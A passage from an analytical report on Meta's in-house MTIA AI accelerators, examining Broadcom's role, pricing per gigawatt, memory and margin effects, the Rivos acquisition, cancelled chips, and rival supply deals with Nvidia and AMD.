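| $20–30 billion (Tan in September) | $20–30 billion | $60–90 billion |

Tan explains the gap by saying that some of the 30 gigawatts will arrive late, because customers first need buildings and power. Broadcom's fiscal year also ends around the start of November, so some deliveries in calendar 2028 will count towards fiscal 2029. But these delays would have to be very large to explain the gap. The two forecasts add up to $345 billion, which at $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt pays for only about 11.5 to 17 gigawatts. That is roughly half of the 30 gigawatts, a bigger shortfall than "somewhat less" suggests.

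Broadcom's AI revenue also includes networking chips for companies that don't buy its XPUs. Excluding those sales would lower the revenue per gigawatt from XPU customers and widen the gap further.

The figures near $11 billion are the better starting point for a cautious estimate, because they rest on revenue forecasts that Broadcom has given to investors. They will prove too low if many of the planned gigawatts slip beyond the forecast period. None of the figures is specific to Meta, and the value of a gigawatt varies between customers. (Dividing $11.5 billion by 476,000 chips gives about $24,000 per accelerator, including Broadcom's networking. At $30 billion it would be $63,000.)

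The Next Web (2026) reports that Meta planned to spend up to $135 billion on capital investment in 2026. At $11.5 billion, the first gigawatt would cost about 9% of that, but Meta will pay most of it after 2026. The $11.5 billion also excludes the buildings and any equipment Meta buys from other companies.

### Wafers, memory and the effect on margins

Besides its design work, Broadcom offers customers access to scarce parts, mainly advanced wafers, HBM and substrates, the layered boards that connect a chip package to the circuit board below. In June, Tan said Broadcom had secured enough for 2026 and 2027 and was working on the two years after that. By September, he said it had also secured the supply for its fiscal 2028 forecast. Broadcom is also opening its own substrate factory in Singapore, which should start production in fiscal 2027.

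Tan didn't say how Broadcom divides this supply among its customers. He said demand for 2027 exceeded the forecast, so Meta may have to compete with much larger buyers if it wants more chips than planned. Meta also has to provide the data centres. Tan said that land, power and buildings determine when new capacity can start running, however many chips Broadcom ships.

Broadcom doesn't supply everything in the rack. In June, its executives summed up the business as "only chips". On the September call, Tan said that Broadcom doesn't necessarily supply the ordinary system memory in AI servers, and that customers have to secure it too. He listed HBM separately, among the things Broadcom had secured, which makes it more likely that Broadcom buys the HBM for its XPUs.

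Thuener's remark that memory is diluting Broadcom's gross margin also suggests that Broadcom buys some of the HBM itself, since HBM that customers bought would not appear in its accounts. Broadcom expected the margin to fall to about 73% in the fiscal fourth quarter, from 78% a year earlier.

Suppose, for example, that Broadcom sells an accelerator for $20,000 and spends $7,000 making it, for a gross margin of 65%. If it then adds $5,000 of HBM and charges the customer $5,500 for it, gross profit rises from $13,000 to $13,500, but revenue rises to $25,500 and the margin drops to 53%.

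Memory isn't the only cause of the lower margin. In June, Broadcom's previous finance chief, Kirsten Spears, attributed the decline to chips growing faster than software, which has a much higher margin. That can't fully explain it, because the margin on chips alone also fell, from about 70% to 67% in one quarter. Over the same quarter, networking dropped from almost 40% of AI revenue to 27%, and Spears said networking chips earn a higher margin than XPUs. Broadcom hasn't published enough to separate the effect of that shift from the cost of memory.

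If Broadcom buys the HBM for MTIA as well, some of the $30 billion to $90 billion estimated above would go to memory makers, and Broadcom would earn much less from MTIA than its revenue suggests. Meta would also have to find its own supply of HBM if it wanted to make the chips without Broadcom.

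## Whether Meta could do without Broadcom

Meta could depend less on Broadcom by taking over Broadcom's work on MTIA, giving that work to another design company, or buying more finished chips from Nvidia, AMD and others. So far, Meta has done only the last of these on a large scale.

### The purchase of Rivos

In 2025 Meta bought Rivos, a chip startup founded by former Apple engineers. This was its biggest step towards customer-owned tooling (COT), which would mean doing Broadcom's work itself. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Is Said to Acquire Chips Startup Rivos to Push AI Effort* cited unnamed sources who said at the time that Meta's chip work was moving too slowly for its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. A Meta spokesperson disputed this.

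Eleven current and former employees described Meta's purchase of Rivos in The Information's *Meta Bought Rivos to Accelerate Its AI Chip Push. It Isn't Working* (June 2026). Several said Meta particularly wanted engineers who lay out a chip's physical design, work it had previously outsourced to partners such as Broadcom. This is the most direct public evidence that Broadcom did this back-end work for Meta, though the employees didn't say on which chips.

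Ma and colleagues put the price of Rivos at more than $2.5 billion and think Meta overpaid. They estimate that Meta could have built a COT team from scratch for perhaps $100 million a year or more, so $2.5 billion would have funded one for up to 25 years. That comparison is a little unfair, because Meta also got Rivos's chip designs, and a new team would have taken time to hire. But Rivos had never mass-produced a chip, so the team Meta bought hadn't yet done the hardest part of Broadcom's job.

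Meta then lost much of the team. Meta had wanted only the engineers working on accelerators and GPUs, but Rivos's founders insisted on selling the whole company. In May 2026, Meta laid off about 125 of the 450 people who had joined from Rivos, according to The Information. Mark Hayter, one of the four co-founders, has also left. Ma and colleagues report that others went to Nuvacore, a new chip startup, once their first Meta shares vested, and that existing Meta managers divided the Rivos engineers among their own groups until little of the startup remained intact.

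Meta told The Information that its chip programme was "executing strongly" and that it had to keep revising its plans because AI models were changing so fast. That may well be true of MTIA as a whole, but it doesn't address whether Meta still has a team that could replace Broadcom.

### Olympus and Phoebe

Meta had planned to use Rivos technology in a chip code-named Olympus, which would have trained its largest AI models. Rivos's processor cores, like Nvidia's GPUs, use SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads), in which a programmer writes instructions for a single thread and the hardware runs many threads together. MTIA uses SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), in which each instruction works on a whole row of numbers at once. Ma and colleagues say the SIMT design attracted Meta because programming it is more like programming an Nvidia GPU.

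News that Meta had dropped Olympus came out in February 2026. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta scraps advanced AI training chip after design roadblocks*, relayed The Information's report that design problems were to blame and that Meta was moving to a simpler chip. Ma and colleagues say more specifically that the packaging and the system around the chip were too ambitious, and that the software was far from ready.

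Yee Jiun Song, who runs Meta's chip programme, confirmed the cancellation in September and emphasised cost. *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖*, an article by 杨 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Olympus was meant to handle both training and inference and to arrive in 2028 or 2029. Song said that a chip costing about 30% more because it did both jobs would be completely unacceptable at a scale of several gigawatts. His explanation is compatible with the reports of technical trouble, since an overambitious package also tends to be expensive. But it is also the explanation that reflects best on Meta, and according to Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Develop Custom Chips to Train Its AI Models* (2026), Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, was still talking about custom training chips in March, after the first reports of the cancellation.

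Ma and colleagues report that Meta will keep its existing architecture through a future chip called the MTIA 600. Rivos technology now has to wait for another project, Phoebe, which The Information says can handle only smaller training jobs. Its schedule has slipped at least twice:

- **Original target for tape-out:** first quarter of 2027
- **Target reported in June 2026:** second quarter of 2027
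- **Target reported in July 2026:** 2028

Some people inside Meta think the company might eventually cancel Phoebe as well, according to Ma and colleagues. Even if Meta keeps it, testing and production would probably delay large-scale use until late 2028 or 2029, near the end of the current Broadcom agreement.

It is also unclear whether Phoebe would reduce Meta's dependence on Broadcom. Using Rivos's architecture and doing without a design partner are separate decisions. Meta could have Broadcom do the physical design of a Rivos-based chip, or have Rivos's layout engineers work on an ordinary MTIA chip. No public report says which company will do Phoebe's physical design.

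### Tan's argument against going it alone

On Broadcom's March 2026 earnings call, Hock Tan argued that customers would not succeed with COT for many years. He said they would need excellent chip designers, leading SerDes and advanced packaging, and would then have to make the chips quickly, in high volume and at good yields. (Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work.)

Tan has an interest in saying this, because investors value Broadcom partly on the assumption that its six XPU customers will stay. But his argument about volume production is a good one, and Meta's experience since then fits it. Hiring people who know how to lay out a chip is much easier than gaining experience in producing hundreds of thousands of large, multi-chiplet packages on schedule, and Rivos had no such experience.

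MTIA's recent progress also supports Tan's case more than Meta's. *Meta's New AI Chip Is Coming in 2027* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Meta received its first 12 Arke chips from TSMC on 1 September 2026, that engineers ran AI models on them immediately, and that their performance came within 2% to 3% of simulations. Meta made the chip with Broadcom, so this result isn't evidence that Meta could have made it alone.

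Google, the most useful comparison, began developing its own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), more than a decade ago. It still uses Broadcom, and Tan expects tens of billions of dollars a year from it, even though Umesh Padval, a semiconductor investor who spoke to The Information, considers Google's and Amazon's chip programmes largely self-sufficient today. If Google still uses Broadcom after that head start, Meta is unlikely to manage without it by 2029.

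However, Google has reportedly brought in MediaTek as a second partner for some of its TPUs. This also weakens Tan's position, because it suggests that a large customer can give Broadcom less work without matching all of its skills, by hiring another company that already has many of them.

### MediaTek, Qualcomm, Arm and Samsung

Meta has relationships with several other chip designers, but few of them clearly involve MTIA. In *Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google*, an article for the Taiwanese trade publication DigiTimes, Liu (2026) cites industry sources who expect Qualcomm and Broadcom to remain key partners in Meta's cloud AI chips. Liu also describes MediaTek as a clear partner and says Arm is involved. These descriptions cover Meta's chip purchasing in general, so they don't show that Qualcomm, MediaTek or Arm works on MTIA.

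MediaTek is the strongest candidate for an alternative to Broadcom. Wccftech, citing DigiTimes, reported in 2025 that MediaTek was designing Arke, which Meta had added to its original plan between Iris and Olympus to save money. Wccftech also reported that Meta and MediaTek already worked together on chips for smart glasses. But by September 2026, Abdullahi and 杨 both named Broadcom as Meta's chip design partner in their accounts of Arke, so Arke is not good evidence that Meta has a working alternative.

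**Arm** has a confirmed role, but it is making a different kind of chip. Meta (2026) announced in March that it and Arm would develop several generations of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run a server. According to The Decoder, Meta plans to use the first of these alongside MTIA, so it does not replace the accelerator or Broadcom's work on it.

Samsung's System LSI design division had been working on a custom chip for Meta. Korean media reported that the project stopped at Meta's request, though the reasons are unclear (Farooqui, 2026, *Meta reportedly ends custom chip development work with Samsung*). The article does not connect the chip to MTIA.

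Besides Broadcom, GUC is the only design company that reports connect to a current MTIA chip. Commercial Times linked it to packaging and wafer processing for what is probably the MTIA 400. If that report is right, Meta may already be dividing the work within a single generation. MTIA's chiplets would make this easier, since Meta could give one chiplet or the packaging to a second company and leave the rest with Broadcom. Reducing Broadcom's share this way seems more realistic than replacing it all at once, though there is no public sign that Meta plans to do this.

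### Chips from other companies

Meta signed large agreements with Nvidia on February 17, 2026, and with AMD on February 24. It also rents chips made by Google and Amazon.

| Seller | What Meta gets | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Millions of GPUs | Probably tens of billions of dollars |
| AMD | Up to 6 gigawatts of equipment over five years | $60 billion or $100 billion |
| Google | Use of TPUs | Billions of dollars |
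| Amazon | Use of Amazon's AI chips | No figure given |

Tech Brew (2026) values the AMD deal at $60 billion, while Bloomingbit's *Meta signs AI chip deal with Google after Nvidia and AMD* values it at $100 billion. Neither explains its figure. According to Çıtak, AMD also gave Meta a warrant, a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares on set terms. If Meta qualifies for those shares and they are worth a lot, the deal's net cost to Meta will be lower than either figure.

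Not all of these purchases take business away from Broadcom. Broadcom develops TPUs with Google, so when Meta uses a TPU, some of the money probably still reaches Broadcom. Nvidia servers can also include Broadcom parts. Ma and colleagues argue that the four Broadcom switches in Meta's H100 server raised Meta's costs and its reliance on Broadcom without reducing its reliance on Nvidia's networking.

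The AMD deal is the most direct threat to MTIA. AMD says it is making a custom GPU for Meta based on its MI450, and lists recommendation and ranking among the workloads behind Meta's demand. Shilov (2026), in *Meta to use custom AMD Instinct MI400 accelerators with 144GB of HBM4*, describes a chip with a third of the usual memory, aimed at recommendation systems. The details in Ma and colleagues match this. They say the custom chip has half as many HBM stacks, with eight layers of memory in each stack instead of twelve:

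**1/2 × 8/12 = 1/3**

They also say the AMD chip has half the compute silicon. MTIA was originally built for recommendation, which is still its largest use, so Meta will have two custom products competing for some of the same jobs. According to Ma and colleagues, Meta chooses between Nvidia, AMD and its own chips by comparing their total cost on different workloads. A cheap AMD chip for recommendation could therefore reduce future MTIA orders and Broadcom's revenue from them.

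Ma and colleagues expect the plan to backfire on AMD. They say TBD Lab, which develops Meta's most advanced models, has no interest in the smaller chip and will vastly prefer Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. If they are right, Meta may buy much less than the 6 gigawatts from AMD.

### How much MTIA might save

Bank of America estimates that Meta could save about $8.5 billion in 2027 by using its own chips. The bank assumes that Meta will add 5 to 6 gigawatts of its own capacity at a cost of about $200 billion, that chips make up 60% of this cost, and that Meta's chips are about 40% cheaper than the alternatives (Duprey, 2026, *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027*).

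Duprey writes that multiplying these assumptions together gives the $8.5 billion, but it doesn't:

**$200 billion × 60% × 40% = $48 billion**

Meta would save that much if it used its own chips for all of the new capacity. A saving of $8.5 billion is about 18% of that amount, so the bank presumably assumes that MTIA replaces about 18% of the chips Meta would otherwise buy. Eighteen percent of 5.5 gigawatts is about one gigawatt, the size of Meta's first commitment.

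The timing looks optimistic, because Tan expects to start delivering the order for the first gigawatt only in the second half of 2027, which would push some of the savings into 2028. Song was more bullish in September, when, according to 杨, he said Meta had committed to deploying more than a gigawatt of its own chips within 12 months.

The assumption that MTIA is 40% cheaper matters even more. The bank's figures imply a cost of about $22 billion per gigawatt for other companies' chips and $13 billion for MTIA. The MTIA figure is close to the $11 billion to $12 billion that analyst Stacy Rasgon calculated from Broadcom's forecasts. But the AMD deal works out at only $10 billion to $17 billion per gigawatt, depending on which reported value is right, and at the low end MTIA would save nothing. The comparison is rough because these totals may cover different equipment, but it suggests that a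 40% saving is more plausible against Nvidia than against AMD.

Custom chips can also save Meta money on the chips it buys elsewhere. Li told analysts that they would give Meta "long term strategic flexibility and supply chain leverage", according to Duprey. Meta can bargain harder with Nvidia and AMD if it can credibly switch to its own chips. In principle, a COT team would give Meta similar leverage over Broadcom even if the team never made a chip, but a threat to replace Broadcom is less convincing after the Rivos layoffs.

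### Changing plans at Meta

Ma and colleagues blame many of Meta's hardware problems on how it manages its engineers. A chip takes about two years to develop, but Meta holds performance reviews every six months and, according to Ma and colleagues, cuts the bottom 10% to 15% of staff each time. They say this encourages managers to start visible projects and then drop them. The employees who spoke to The Information made much the same complaint, though the two outlets may have talked to some of the same people.

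The clearest example is Meta's order of Nvidia's GB200 system. Most customers bought it with two GPUs for each CPU, but Meta ordered a version with one because recommendation models need more CPU power and memory. Ma and colleagues calculate that this made the system 14% more expensive to own and run, and they say the decision cost Meta billions of dollars. Meta went back to the normal configuration for the next version. Ma and colleagues see the half-size AMD chip as a repeat of the same mistake.

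SemiAnalysis sells research on these products, urges Meta to change course, and estimated the cost figures itself. Meta's engineers may have had better data on what their recommendation models needed. Still, the plans for Meta's own chips have changed often enough to make the general criticism believable. Besides cancelling Olympus, Meta dropped one version of Iris, according to Bloomingbit. Wccftech had reported that Meta intended to mass-produce Iris by the end of 2025, about nine months before the date in Meta's later memo.

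When Meta cancels a chip, Broadcom probably absorbs some of the disruption, because it can move engineers and manufacturing capacity between customers. If Meta did the work itself, each cancellation would leave it with idle specialists.

### Replacing MTIA or replacing Broadcom

Meta could replace MTIA with GPUs more easily than it could replace Broadcom within MTIA. It made a similar switch in 2022, when it scrapped the rollout of an early in-house inference chip and turned to Nvidia GPUs, according to DCD, a data-centre news outlet. The switch was expensive because Meta had to redesign its data centres and cancel several projects, and the new sites needed liquid cooling and 24 to 32 times as much networking capacity.

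A switch today should be less disruptive than in 2022, when Meta was still training its models on CPUs. Meta now runs GPUs on a huge scale, and its newest MTIA racks already need a lot of power and cooling. MTIA is also a fairly small part of Meta's computing power. Meta plans to have 14 gigawatts in 2027, according to Paul and colleagues, so a gigawatt of MTIA would be about 7% of it. Meta would mainly lose money, and it might have to wait for GPUs if Nvidia and AMD had already promised their supply to others.

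Replacing Broadcom would take longer. Meta was already testing the MTIA 450 in September 2026 and expected to finish designing the MTIA 500 about a month later, so changing the main design partner for either chip would seriously delay it. A new partner that started a two-year design in late 2026 would deliver its first chip around the end of 2028. The partner would also have to supply its own SerDes and HBM connections, or Meta would have to license them, and the chip would have to work with Meta's existing racks and network.

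A rough calculation shows how risky this could be. Suppose Meta pays Broadcom $11.5 billion per gigawatt and half of that is gross profit. If Meta took over all of Broadcom's work successfully, it could save at most $5.75 billion per gigawatt, before paying for its own engineers and licences. If the chip failed and Meta had to buy GPUs instead, it would lose the saving from MTIA, which is about $8.7 billion per gigawatt on Bank of America's assumptions. The attempt would then be worthwhile only if it had at least a 60% chance of success:

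**8.7 ÷ (8.7 + 5.75) ≈ 60%**

The 50% margin is only an illustration, and failure would cost Meta less if AMD's chips were cheap. But the calculation helps explain why Meta might keep paying Broadcom even if Broadcom's margin seems high.

None of these options would end Meta's dependence on TSMC or the makers of HBM. TSMC manufactures Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs as well as MTIA, and all of these chips use HBM. If Meta dropped Broadcom but kept MTIA, it would have to secure wafers, packaging and memory itself, in competition with Broadcom and Nvidia. Suppliers might not give Meta priority. Ma and colleagues report that some already prefer to work on Amazon's or Google's designs because Meta has so often cancelled orders they thought they had won.
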